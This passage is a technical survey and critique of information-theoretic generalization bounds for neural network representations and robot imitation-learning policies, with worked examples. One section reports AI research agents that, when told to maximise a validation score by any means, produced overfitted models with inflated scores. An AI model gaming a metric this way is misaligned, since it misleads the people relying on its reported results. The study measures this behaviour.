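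This ordering of I(φ;S) is guaranteed only if I(φ;S) measures the information in the encoder's weights. The paper also states it for the encoder as a function from inputs to representations, but there it can fail. If a late layer always produced zero, the function up to that layer would contain no information about S, whatever the earlier layers had stored. The theorem allows I(φ;S) to be measured either way.

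At the output layer the encoder is the whole network, and no decoder remains that could overfit. The bound there contains no I(X;Z|Y). If the loss is 0 or 1, it is

gap ≤ √( ((I(φ;S) + G₄) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

when one considers the output layer alone. An inner layer improves on this only if its sum of the two quantities, multiplied by G₃², is less than half of the information in the whole network, again ignoring the additive terms. This can happen when the decoder stores a great deal about the training set. A narrow enough representation then limits the damage, because the guarantee for an inner layer holds whatever the decoder has learned.

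### When compression lowers the bound

With the constants unchanged, compressing Z lowers the leading term only if I(X;Z|Y) falls by more bits than I(φ;S) rises. The robot with 16 scenes and 5 demonstrations shows both outcomes. In one design the encoder keeps the whole scene and needs no training. In another, training chooses which of four features to keep: the side or one of the three background bits. In the last, the encoder memorises, with an output of "right" for the right-hand scenes it has seen and "left" for all others. The averages over possible sets of demonstrations, in bits, are:

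| Encoder | I(X;Z\|Y) | I(φ;S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole scene | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Keeps one chosen feature, when training finds the side | 0 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Memorises the demonstrated scenes | 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

An encoder that chooses among four features can store at most 2 bits about the demonstrations, and its choice can remove 3 superfluous bits. An encoder that memorises the demonstrations removes 2.6 superfluous bits but adds 6.7 bits of encoder information, so the sum of the two quantities more than doubles. Moving the memorising from the decoder to the encoder leaves the average error on new scenes at 36%, the same as for the robot that kept the whole scene, memorised in the decoder and guessed on unfamiliar scenes.

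None of these sums gives a useful guarantee with only five demonstrations, but the comparison also applies to larger problems. Compression is most likely to lower the bound when the encoder can learn only a limited amount from S, as in transfer learning, an example Kawaguchi and colleagues give. Most of the encoder's training then uses other data, so I(φ;S) is likely to be small. Permitting only a few encoders, as with the four features, has the same effect.

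A flexible encoder trained only on S has no such limit. Kawaguchi and colleagues expect a trade-off between I(X;Z|Y) and the encoder information, since an encoder that depends more on S can more easily discard superfluous information while still fitting the training labels. The encoder information need not always rise, though, because a compression penalty might steer training towards the same simple encoder for most samples and so lower both quantities. Measuring I(X;Z|Y) alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

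### Bounds on the information in all the weights

Theorem 2 builds on an older idea that uses no representation at all. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, considered the information between the training set and everything the learning algorithm outputs, which for a network means all the weights, W. For a loss between 0 and 1 and information in bits, they proved that

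average gap ≤ √( I(W;S) · ln 2 / 2n )

where the average is over training sets and any randomness in training.

The proof compares the average loss of the weights on the training set that produced them with their average loss on an unrelated set of the same size, which equals the average expected loss. The difference is the average gap. It arises entirely from the dependence between W and S, and a general inequality limits how far that dependence can shift an average when the mutual information is small. For the memorising network, 1,000 bits of mutual information would give a bound of 0.59, close to the true gap of 0.5, but the network's actual mutual information is higher.

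The version for a single training set is much weaker. To bound the gap with probability 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky divide the information by δ. With 100 bits and 50,000 examples, their bound on the average gap is 2.6 percentage points, but with δ = 0.05 the bound for a single training set is 24 points. Theorem 2 avoids this division, but its bound is looser when training is random or the distribution of encoders is uneven.

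Apart from these differences, Theorem 2 at the output layer is a bound of the same kind, as Kawaguchi and colleagues point out. The theorem is new in its use of inner layers, where superfluous information in Z can replace whatever the decoder has stored about S.

The information in the weights can also overstate the generalization gap. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that weights may contain information about the training data that the network never uses for prediction. For example, a network could store every training photograph in weights that have no connection to its output. I(W;S) would then be very large, but the gap would be the same as without those weights. Theorem 2 allows the encoder to be treated as a function, which excludes such unused weights. However, the information in a function is harder to estimate, and the experiments of Kawaguchi and colleagues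 use the weights.

### Objections to Theorem 2

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, raise three concerns about Theorem 2. They question whether I(φ;S) stays roughly constant as n grows, since both the training set and the trained encoder change with n. The memorising encoder is an example where it does not. This does not contradict the theorem, which includes I(φ;S) explicitly, but it rules out the simple rate √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n) for trained encoders in general. Kawaguchi and colleagues derive that rate only for a fixed encoder.

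Their next concern is that the bound depends on entropies rather than on mutual information. G₂ contains H(Z|X,Y), the noise in the encoder's output, and G₄ contains H(φ|S), the randomness of training. Adding these to the two information terms gives H(Z|Y) + H(φ). The algebra is correct, and the extra terms matter whenever noise is present. If the encoder and training are both deterministic, the extra terms are zero and the information terms equal the entropies.

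The appendix of Kawaguchi and colleagues describes a trade-off in how one treats the random seed. Fixing the seed makes training deterministic, while treating it as random raises H(φ|S) and may lower I(φ;S). Treating the seed as random cannot reduce this part of the bound on average, however, because the two terms sum to H(φ), and the encoder's entropy when the seed is unknown is never lower than its average entropy when the seed is known.

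By contrast, noise can reduce the bound of Xu and Raginsky, who propose adding it during learning because it hides details of the training set and so lowers I(W;S). Hiding information in this way does not reduce the bound in Theorem 2.

G₃ adds up contributions from about 2^H(Z|Y) typical values of Z. Each contribution contains the square root of a probability, and the square roots of T probabilities sum to at most √T. With a loss of at most 1, G₃ can therefore grow no faster than about 2^(H(Z|Y)/2). Sefidgaran and colleagues also warn that G₃ might grow in proportion to the number of values if the contributions do not fall off quickly, which overstates the worst case. The slower growth is still exponential in H(Z|Y), and the examples with a fixed encoder show that it can make the bound vacuous.

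### A claim that I(X;Z) is enough

A bound without any encoder information would have to explain away the memorising encoder. Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, offer one for robots that estimate their own movement from cameras and motion sensors. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 states that

average gap ≤ η^(L/2) · √( 2σ² · I(X;Z) / n )

where L is the number of layers that lose information, η is a constant below 1, and σ is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The information is in natural units, in which one bit is 0.69. They conclude that minimising I(X;Z) tightens a bound on the gap, and that this holds for bottleneck methods generally.

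For the memorising encoder, with at most 1 bit and 1,000 examples, the formula gives at most 0.019, but the true gap is 0.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions exclude this network. Zhang and colleagues assume that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the weights, so the output alone must determine exactly which input the network received and which weights it has. The memorising network violates this assumption because it gives the same answer to nearly every input.

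The assumption also excludes compression. The prediction depends on the input only through Z, so if the prediction identifies the input, Z must identify it too, and I(X;Z) equals the full entropy H(X). The lemma behind the theorem gives the same result, since its lower bound on I(X;Z) is I(X;W) + H(X|W), which equals H(X). Every encoder that satisfies the assumption therefore has the same I(X;Z), so there is nothing to minimise. No layer can lose information about the input either, so L is zero and the factor η^(L/2) equals 1.

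The theorem also has a problem whether X means a single input or the whole training set. Its proof relies on a theorem of Xu and Raginsky, which uses the information that the weights carry about the whole training set. If X is a single input, that quantity is missing. If X is the whole training set, its entropy grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the denominator. With a billion equally likely inputs, the bound would be about 3.2 for any number of examples.

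Zhang and colleagues concede that the one-to-one assumption may be "conservative", but suggest that it could hold when a pretrained network supplies the input features and the space of predictions is large. However, a good odometry system ought to violate the assumption, because it should report the same movement when a car moves forward one metre on any street. The stated purpose of Zhang and colleagues' method is to discard details that have nothing to do with movement.

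Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. On KITTI, a set of recorded car journeys, their camera-only system had an average translation error of 0.0607 metres, against 0.0658 for a standard network. The standard network lacked both the random representation and an additional model that predicts the representation from the current movement and the previous representation, so the improvement could come from either rather than from compression.

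## Bounds that measure compression without I(X;Z)

For an ordinary deterministic network, the mutual information in these theorems is often infinite or the same at every layer, so several groups have measured compression in other ways. Some count the bits needed to describe the network's representations of training and new examples together, and others measure how easily an observer could tell the two kinds of example apart.

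### Where mutual information breaks down

Sefidgaran and colleagues collect objections to I(X;Z) from earlier papers, including those by Amjad and Geiger and by Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk. One objection concerns continuous inputs. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an encoder outputs Z = X/1000, the encoder squeezes the input into a tiny interval, but Z still determines X exactly, so I(X;Z) is infinite. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that the same can happen in deterministic networks with a one-to-one activation function such as the sigmoid. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) can merge many inputs into one value because it outputs zero for every negative input. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network has finite I(X;Z|Y) for some continuous input distributions.

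Real inputs are digital, which makes I(X;Z) finite but not much more useful. If no two inputs produce the same Z, I(X;Z) equals H(X) whatever the weights. For 50,000 distinct and equally likely images, it is 15.6 bits before and after training at every layer that keeps the images distinct, so penalizing it has no effect.

Mutual information also does not depend on how the encoder arranges its values. Suppose one encoder numbers the robot's sixteen scenes so that left-hand objects get 0 to 7 and right-hand objects get 8 to 15, while another assigns the same numbers at random. Both keep all 4 bits. With the orderly numbering, the decoder can be a single cutoff with only 17 possible positions, so the finite-list bound for 100 demonstrations is 18 percentage points. With the random numbering, the decoder generally has to be chosen from all possible tables of sixteen entries, and the bound is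 27 points.

The binning of Kawaguchi and colleagues removes the infinite values, but its added term (twice the largest change in loss caused by rounding) can be large. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. With 1,024 bins, the rounded Z has 10 bits and the added term is 0.001. With 8 bins, it has 3 bits and the added term is 0.125. If the loss is instead 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, rounding can turn a correct answer into an error wherever a bin straddles the decoder's decision boundary. The added term is then 2 and the bound is vacuous. Binning also does not help with scrambling, because mutual information does not depend on the order of the rounded values.

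### Describing training and new examples together

The alternative that Sefidgaran and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses a description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down in an agreed code. They pool the n training examples with n new ones, known as a ghost set because it exists only for the analysis. The trained encoder turns all 2n inputs into representations. A probability distribution Q over these representations, called the prior, supplies the code: a set of values with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits to describe. For K classes, they proved that

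average gap ≤ 2√( (2·MDL + K + 2) / n )

where MDL, the minimum description length, is the average length of the description in natural units. If the encoder is stochastic, MDL leaves out the entropy of the encoder's own noise, which Theorem 2 of Kawaguchi and colleagues includes. The average is over training sets, but there is also a version for a single training set, where the permitted failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm. Two later papers from the same group quote the bound without the leading 2. The figures below keep it.

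Q may depend on the encoder and on all 2n examples, but the probability it gives must stay the same when representations are swapped between examples of the same class. Without this symmetry condition, Q could give probability 1 to the representations that occurred, and every description would have length zero.

Suppose the pool contains four scenes with the object on the left, two from the demonstrations and two new. If the encoder outputs A for the demonstrated scenes and B for the new ones, Q must assign AABB the same probability as each of the other five arrangements of two As and two Bs. That probability is at most 1/6, so the description takes at least log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. If the encoder outputs A for all four scenes, there is only one arrangement and the description takes no bits.

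The proof first replaces the true distribution of the representations with Q, which adds MDL to the bound. Under Q, every arrangement within a class is equally likely, so chance determines whether the decoder's errors fall among the training examples or the new ones, and a large difference between the two error rates is unlikely. The term K + 2 allows for the two halves containing different numbers of examples from each class.

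In this argument, only the representations and the resulting predictions move between the halves, while the inputs and labels stay in place. Moving whole examples would change the training set and therefore the trained decoder. Sefidgaran and colleagues chose this form of symmetry to avoid that, so their bound holds for any decoder, however badly it overfits.

The bound can be computed for the encoder that memorises 1,000 random labels. About 1,000 of the 2,000 pooled examples have the label 1. The encoder outputs 1 for the half of them that were in the training set and 0 for all other examples. Identifying that half takes about 995 bits, or 690 nats, which gives a bound of 2.35. The bound holds, since the true gap is 0.5, but it is vacuous.

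However, under the symmetry condition, any variation within a class increases the MDL, even variation that has nothing to do with the training set. In the four-scene example, the arrangement ABAB takes as many bits to describe as AABB. A robot whose fixed encoder keeps the side and one background bit has two equally likely values of Z in each class, so each representation takes about 1 bit to describe. With many demonstrations, the MDL is about 1.39n and the bound stays at about 3.3 as n grows, while the finite-list bound for the same encoder goes to zero.

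### Representations in tight clusters

Sefidgaran and colleagues also allow lossy coding, which describes the representations approximately. In one of their examples, X is spread over the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder outputs −1 + X/5 when X is below one half and 1 + X/5 when it is above, so the values of Z form two narrow clusters. I(X;Z) is infinite, but a code that records only the cluster uses 1 bit and is off by less than 0.05 on average.

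The lossy version of the theorem calculates MDL using a simplified encoder instead of the trained one. The bound then includes an extra term ε, which limits how much the simplification lowers the average gap. The decoder still receives the original representations. If each class forms one tight cluster, for both training and new examples, one can round every representation to the centre of its cluster. The label then determines the rounded value, so MDL is zero. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the bound is 3.1 percentage points plus ε.

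ε is hard to know because it depends on the gap that the theorem is meant to bound. Rounding every representation to the same value, for instance, would also make MDL zero. The simplified network would then give the same answer for every input and have a gap near zero, so ε would be about equal to the true gap, and the theorem would show only that the gap is at most itself plus 3.1 points. A useful guarantee requires showing separately that rounding hardly changes the predictions, for example because the clusters lie far from the decoder's decision boundaries.

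### Whether any value is informative

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, improved the bound for networks with few training errors. Their theorem limits a measure of the distance between the error rates on the two halves of the pool. When there are no training errors, and leaving aside a smaller term for differences in class frequencies, it implies

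average gap ≤ (MDL + log₂ n) / n

with MDL in bits. The older bound contains the square root of MDL/n, which is much larger than MDL/n when both are small. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the older bound guarantees a gap of at most 5 points only if the descriptions of all 100,000 representations total about 14 bits. The newer one allows nearly 2,500 bits.

Even 2,500 bits is only 0.025 bits per representation, and a network that makes mistakes can easily need more. Suppose every training image lies in the cluster of its class, but 5% of new images fall into a wrong cluster, spread evenly over the other nine. The decoder reads the class from the cluster, so the true gap is 5 points. A symmetric code has to record which images are in a wrong cluster and which cluster each is in, which takes about 0.25 bits per representation. The 2025 bound is then about 50 points and the 2023 bound about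 166. Only lossy coding could lower these figures, and it would have to remove the errors, which would move them into ε.

Neither paper reports the bound for a trained network. The 2025 paper plots both bounds for the image dataset CIFAR-10, but against a range of assumed values of MDL/n. It describes the bounds as "non-vacuous" in the sense that they are finite. It remains unknown whether either bound is below 100% for any network in the experiments.

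### Learning the prior during training

Both papers also use the description length as a training penalty. They compare it with the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which penalises the distance between each representation's distribution and one fixed Gaussian. The 2023 method replaces this Gaussian with five per class that move during training. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy rose from 62.5% with VIB to 64% with the new penalty and 65% with its lossy version.

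The 2025 method gives each class a weighted mixture of 20 Gaussians. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each of 64 coordinates, and training then repeats the following steps on small batches of images:

- For each image, compute how much each Gaussian of its class contributes. The share is proportional to the Gaussian's weight times exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the image's representation from that Gaussian.
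- Move each Gaussian a little towards the average of the representations, weighted by these shares. The means and weights move 1% of the way, and the variances 0.05%.
- Add a penalty to the classification loss. In its simplest form, the penalty for an image is −log Σ weight × exp(−KL), summed over the Gaussians of its class.

The penalty is small when a representation lies close to any of its class's Gaussians, so a class can form several clusters. The experiments used a lossy version, which adds noise to the representations when computing the penalty but not when passing them to the decoder. They covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph in 100 classes), USPS (handwritten digits) and INTEL (landscapes in six classes). Sefidgaran and colleagues report these test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

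| Encoder and data | No penalty | VIB | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Small network, USPS | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Small network, INTEL | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, and the 2025 method beats VIB by 1.1 to 5.5 points. The table gives each method's best test accuracy over all penalty strengths, which inflates the results of every method that has a strength to tune. ResNet18, a larger network, was pretrained on a big public image collection, which left less for a new penalty to improve.

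These gains are weak evidence for the theorem because the penalty, unlike MDL, covers only the training half of the pool. New examples are unavailable during training. The encoder that memorises labels would therefore have a very low penalty. Its output on the training set is exactly the label, so a separate prior for each class describes it in almost no bits. The extra bits due to memorising come from the new examples, which the penalty leaves out.

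Fitting the Gaussians to the training half also breaks the symmetry condition slightly. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove two versions of the bound that hold under small violations. One allows the prior to be nearly symmetric except with probability δ, but the term this adds to the bound is negligible only when δ is close to e^(−2n) or smaller. With 50,000 examples and a δ of one in a million, that term alone is almost 2. The other version requires the prior to be differentially private, meaning that changing one training example barely changes which prior the method picks. They leave the question of how far their own prior departs from symmetry for later work.

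Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi (2025), in *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, extend the approach to several encoders that each see a different view of the same object, and to the prediction of numbers. If the squared distance between any two targets is at most R, the average gap in squared error is at most

R√(8·MDL/n) + R√(2/n)

This case is closer to a robot that outputs continuous movements, but it has no classes to shuffle within. Q must therefore be symmetric over the whole pool, so MDL counts useful bits as well as superfluous ones. Even the best encoder for the reaching robot, which keeps only the side the object is on, needs 1 bit per representation. The bound is then about 3.3R, more than three times the largest possible squared error.

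### Telling old examples from new ones

A related family of bounds starts from n pairs of examples. For each pair, a fair coin decides which example goes into the training set, and the other stays out. An observer then sees all the pairs and something the training produced, and tries to work out how the coins fell. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced this idea in 2020 with the network's weights as the evidence. A year later, Harutyunyan and colleagues used the network's predictions on all 2n examples. If C stands for the coin tosses, the bound is

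average gap ≤ √( 2 · I(predictions; C | pairs) / n )

in natural units. The quantity under the root is called functional conditional mutual information. A pair can reveal at most 1 bit, so the bound never exceeds 1.18, even for a deterministic network with continuous inputs.

For the encoder that memorises random labels, the predictions reveal the coin unless both examples in the pair have the label 0. They therefore reveal 0.75 bits per pair on average, which gives a bound of 1.02. This is still vacuous, but it is much closer to the true gap of 0.5 than the description-length bound of 2.35.

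The 2023 paper by Sefidgaran and colleagues gives a slightly stronger version of this bound and an example in which a simple classifier makes it small. The classifier outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a learned cutoff. Its predictions carry up to 1 bit about the input, however many examples there are. On 2n given points, a cutoff can produce only 2n + 1 different sets of predictions, so the predictions carry at most log(2n + 1) of information about the coins. With 1,000 training examples, the average gap is at most 12 percentage points. The number of sets is small because the code can use the order of the inputs. The symmetry condition for representations prevents this because it requires equal probability however the representations of a class are distributed over its inputs.

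*Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predictions in the bound with the representations. The new inequality holds when the loss is a fixed function of the representation and the label, which excludes a decoder trained on the same data. With such a decoder, the inequality can fail. For example, the robot that keeps the whole scene has a fixed encoder, so its representations contain no information about which scenes were in the demonstrations, and the formula gives a gap of zero. But its decoder memorises the demonstrations, and the actual gap averages 36 points with 5 demonstrations.

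Computing the information would take many training runs, so Lyu and colleagues train a second network, the critic, alongside the classifier. The critic receives the representations of one training image and one image from outside the training set, joined in random order, and learns to recognise the order. Training penalises the classifier's encoder when the critic succeeds. They also use the critic's scores to compute the "recognizability" of the representations, which is 0 if the critic does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right.

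They prove that recognizability is at most the information about the coins plus 0.31. A generalization guarantee would need the opposite inequality, because low recognizability does not imply low information. In their experiments, recognizability followed the generalization gap as the training set grew, but they acknowledge that it sometimes underestimated the gap.

The penalty lowered test error. Lyu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,250, 5,000 or 20,000 images from each of three datasets, with 25 runs per setting. Their method had the lowest mean error in all nine settings. On CIFAR-10, for example, it reduced the error from 61.5% to 59.2% with 1,250 training images and from 32.8% to 31.1% with 20,000, compared with 59.8% and 31.8% for VIB. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the errors with 5,000 training images were 19.5% without a penalty, 18.9% with VIB and 17.4%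 with their method.

The comparison with VIB is not quite even, because the new method also uses unlabelled images from a validation set, and Lyu and colleagues credit these images for its advantage. The choice of images matters a lot. When the unlabelled images were house numbers instead, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 20,000 images had an error of 37.1%, compared with 32.8% without any penalty, presumably because the critic could tell a house number from an animal without learning anything about overfitting.

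### Short descriptions of a research strategy

Description-length bounds can be informative when the total description is short. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies one to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent writes training code, trains a model, checks the model's score on a validation set and tries again. After many rounds, the best score may reflect luck with those validation examples. The bottleneck limits what the agent learns about the validation set and does not involve the inner layers of the models it trains.

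In one experiment, the agent received a single bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible records of feedback leading up to the seventh improvement, so specifying one takes 24 bits. Once the training data and random choices are fixed, each record leads to one model, so the finite-list bound applies. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound guarantees that the last model's validation accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. A tighter calculation gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points on five classification tasks, at 95% confidence. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on a separate test set by at most 1.9 points, and the difference was within the margin for every task.

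Across eight datasets, which also included language modelling and image generation, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues also had a fresh agent, with no access to the validation set, rebuild the models from a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). For 38 of 41 models, the rebuilt version scored within 5% of the original or beat it.

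When they instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models overfitted badly, and even a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of those models' inflated scores. The guarantee assumes that the language model behind the agent did not memorise the validation examples during its own earlier training. It also does not bound the gap between training loss and expected loss. A model may have memorised its whole training set and still have a validation score that accurately estimates its performance on new data.

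## Bounds for policies

During training, a policy that copies an expert is an ordinary predictor, so the bounds for classifiers seem to apply to robot policies too. Wang uses them to study whether to freeze a large pretrained vision network or keep training it on the demonstrations. The bounds are harder to apply once the policy acts, because its actions affect what it sees.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

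Robot designers disagree on whether to freeze the encoder. Wang contrasts GR00T N1, a robot model with a frozen encoder, with π0, whose designers fine-tuned it by continuing to train all its weights on robot data. The designers of another model, Otter, found that fine-tuning the encoder can make a robot worse at handling unfamiliar objects.

For a frozen encoder, Wang uses Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues, in which the only information term is I(X;Z|Y). For a fine-tuned encoder, Wang uses their Theorem 2, which adds the encoder information, I(φ;S). Wang concludes that freezing the encoder, or fine-tuning it only lightly, can reduce the generalization gap, as long as the training loss stays comparable to that of full fine-tuning.

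Freezing the vision network removes I(φ;S) from the bound, but a general-purpose network may keep a lot of superfluous detail. The theorems support only the conditional claim that fine-tuning gives a lower sum than freezing if it discards more superfluous bits than it stores about the demonstrations. Wang does not estimate either quantity for a real robot.

The condition on training loss also matters, because a smaller generalization gap does not help if the training loss rises by more than the gap shrinks. Wang acknowledges that a pretrained encoder usually cannot reach a very low training loss, so the advice may seldom apply to a completely frozen encoder.

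The number of possible actions is also a problem. The theorems assume a finite number of classes, |Y|, and the multiplier G₃ contains √(2|Y|). If a robot arm has seven motors and each accepts 256 commands, there are 2⁵⁶ possible actions and this factor is about 380 million. The bound is then useless unless the policy's loss is almost zero on nearly all typical representations. Wang does not discuss this factor.

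### From varied actions to a smaller bound

Wang's second argument concerns the demonstrations. Image generators can draw a man on a horse eating a hamburger without having seen such a picture, but robot policies rarely generalize so well. Wang points out that one caption fits many images, while an expert in a given situation nearly always does the same thing. In the notation of information theory, H(Y|X) is high for image generation and low for robot data. The two fields differ in many other ways, including the amount of data, so the comparison is only a starting point. The argument itself has six steps:

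| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| More varied actions are closer to a uniform distribution | Exact, for a fixed range of actions |
| A nearly uniform distribution has nearly the same height everywhere | Lemma 1: true for a finite list of actions, false for continuous ones |
| If the heights are similar, changing the weights barely changes the likelihood | Theorem 4: an approximation, with no proof |
| This sensitivity to the weights matches the curvature of the loss | A common approximation near a good solution |
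| Low curvature means little information in the weights | Borrowed, from a model with noisy weights |
| Little information in the weights means a smaller bound | Borrowed, from Theorem 2 |

Lemma 1 relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. Wang applies it to differences in probability density, which the inequality does not limit. Suppose an expert's action is a number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly from the whole range 99% of the time and from one interval of width 0.0001 the other 1%. This distribution is so close to uniform that, under the lemma, its density could differ from the uniform density by at most 0.27, but in that interval it differs by 100.

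With a finite list of actions, the lemma holds, but the next step can still fail. Theorem 4 puts an upper limit on the Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an action changes with the weights. Suppose a network computes a score t and reaches right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a standard way to choose between two categories. Its Fisher information about t is p(1 − p). When the expert chooses left and right equally often, Theorem 4 gives a limit of zero, but the true value is 0.25, the highest possible. When the expert reaches right 99% of the time, the true value is only about 0.01. More varied actions therefore make this likelihood steeper. Wang's conclusion holds for a network that outputs the centre of a bell curve with spread σ, because the Fisher information about the centre is 1/σ², so doubling the spread cuts it to a quarter.

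The fifth step comes from Achille and Soatto's *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). They multiply each weight by random noise. Where the loss is flat, the weights can take more noise before predictions get worse, so they need less precision and can carry less information about the training set. Halving the total curvature of the loss lowers their bound on this information by half a bit per weight. The bound also contains an arbitrary constant, which Achille and Soatto drop because it doesn't affect training, so the formula can compare the information in two solutions but can't give the amount in either.

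The noise causes trouble in the last step too, because hiding information behind noise does not lower the bound in Theorem 2.

Wang adds that varied actions help training escape poor solutions, citing a formula by Xie, Sato and Sugiyama in which escape time grows exponentially with the height of a barrier in the loss. Wang uses Lemma 1 to bound this height, but the lemma compares two actions under a single setting of the weights, while the barrier separates two settings.

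The paper has no experiments, and other groups' results count against the general advice to collect more varied actions. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, found that in several sets of human demonstrations, less consistent actions in the same state were often associated with worse policies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied one source of inconsistency, differences in how fast people move a robot along the same path. They trained a network to predict the usual speed for each observation, then rescaled the demonstrated actions to match it. On four tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain they got from 2.5 times the pretraining data. They kept the variety in paths, which they regard as a choice between real strategies.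 These experiments do not test Wang's bound, because they measured performance and not the generalization gap, but they are relevant to the advice, which is meant to improve performance.

### Frames within a demonstration

The borrowed theorems assume that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Frames in a robot demonstration are not independent, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. One hundred demonstrations of 200 frames each provide 20,000 observation-action pairs, but if each demonstration takes place in one kitchen, they include at most 100 kitchens.

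With 10 bits of information and G₃ set to 1, the leading term √(10 · ln 2 / n) is 0.019 if the examples are the 20,000 frames and 0.26 if they are the 100 demonstrations. In the second case, Z must include the representations of all 200 frames in a demonstration, so 0.26 assumes that the same 10 bits describe every frame, as they might if they encode the kitchen. If each frame contributed 10 new bits, the total would be 2,000 bits and the leading term would be 3.7.

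Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also use n for the number of demonstrations. They note that longer demonstrations do not in general improve the guarantee on the error per action, even when there are only two policies to choose from. Suppose the two policies differ only when a drawer is stuck, which happens in 1% of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that none includes a stuck drawer, however many frames each one has.

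### From wrong actions to lost reward

A robot that moves its hand slightly wrong sees a slightly different scene, which may lead to a larger mistake, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Behaviour cloning keeps the error low on the states the expert visited, but the robot also needs a low error on the states it reaches itself. Belkhale and colleagues bound the difference between the two sets of states by a sum of errors, each weighted in proportion to the time remaining. In a task of 200 steps, an error on the first step counts 200 times as much as the same error on the last.

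Foster and colleagues start from the standard inequality for turning errors into lost reward. Let H be the number of steps, R the largest total reward, and e the average error per action on the expert's own states. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state,

lost reward ≤ R · H · e

The chance of at least one wrong action in H steps is at most H · e, and in the worst case a single wrong action loses the whole reward. With 200 steps and an error of 0.1%, the robot may lose up to 20% of the reward. With an error of 1%, the bound is 200%, which is vacuous. Ross and Bagnell showed earlier that the bound cannot be improved in general, because some tasks with only three states reach it.

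This makes a bound on the generalization gap much less useful for a policy. A guarantee that the policy loses at most 10% of the reward over 200 steps requires an error per action of at most 0.05%. Even with zero training error, 10 bits of information and G₃ = 1, the leading term falls to 0.05% only with about 28 million demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues avoid the factor H by changing the training loss. Their method minimizes the sum of log(1/p) over all actions in a demonstration, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. This loss is already common in practice. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite list of M policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ

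lost reward ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

The proof uses the probability that a run contains any disagreement with the expert. Until the first disagreement, the robot and the expert pass through the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's demonstrations are enough to estimate it. The bound does not depend on the number of steps H if the policy uses the same weights at every step. If it had separate weights for each step, ln M would grow with H.

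In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the share of reward lost. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences did increase it, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

This bound has no term for I(X;Z|Y), but a fixed encoder can still lower it by reducing the number of possible decoders. Suppose the robot with sixteen scenes has to choose left or right at each of many steps. With 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.18R if the encoder keeps everything, 0.52R if it keeps the side and one background bit, and 0.41R if it keeps only the side. The bound applies only if the encoder keeps whatever the expert's choice depends on. If the encoder drops the side, no decoder can match the expert.

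Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy than deterministic ones. Doubling the number of demonstrations, n, halves the bound for a deterministic expert. For a partly random expert, the bound generally falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in the worst case, even when there are only two possible policies. The size of the 1/√n term depends on how much the expert's different choices affect the expected reward. If going left or right round an obstacle works equally well, choosing between them at random adds nothing to the term. Wang does not distinguish this harmless randomness from inconsistency that affects the outcome.

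### Continuous actions

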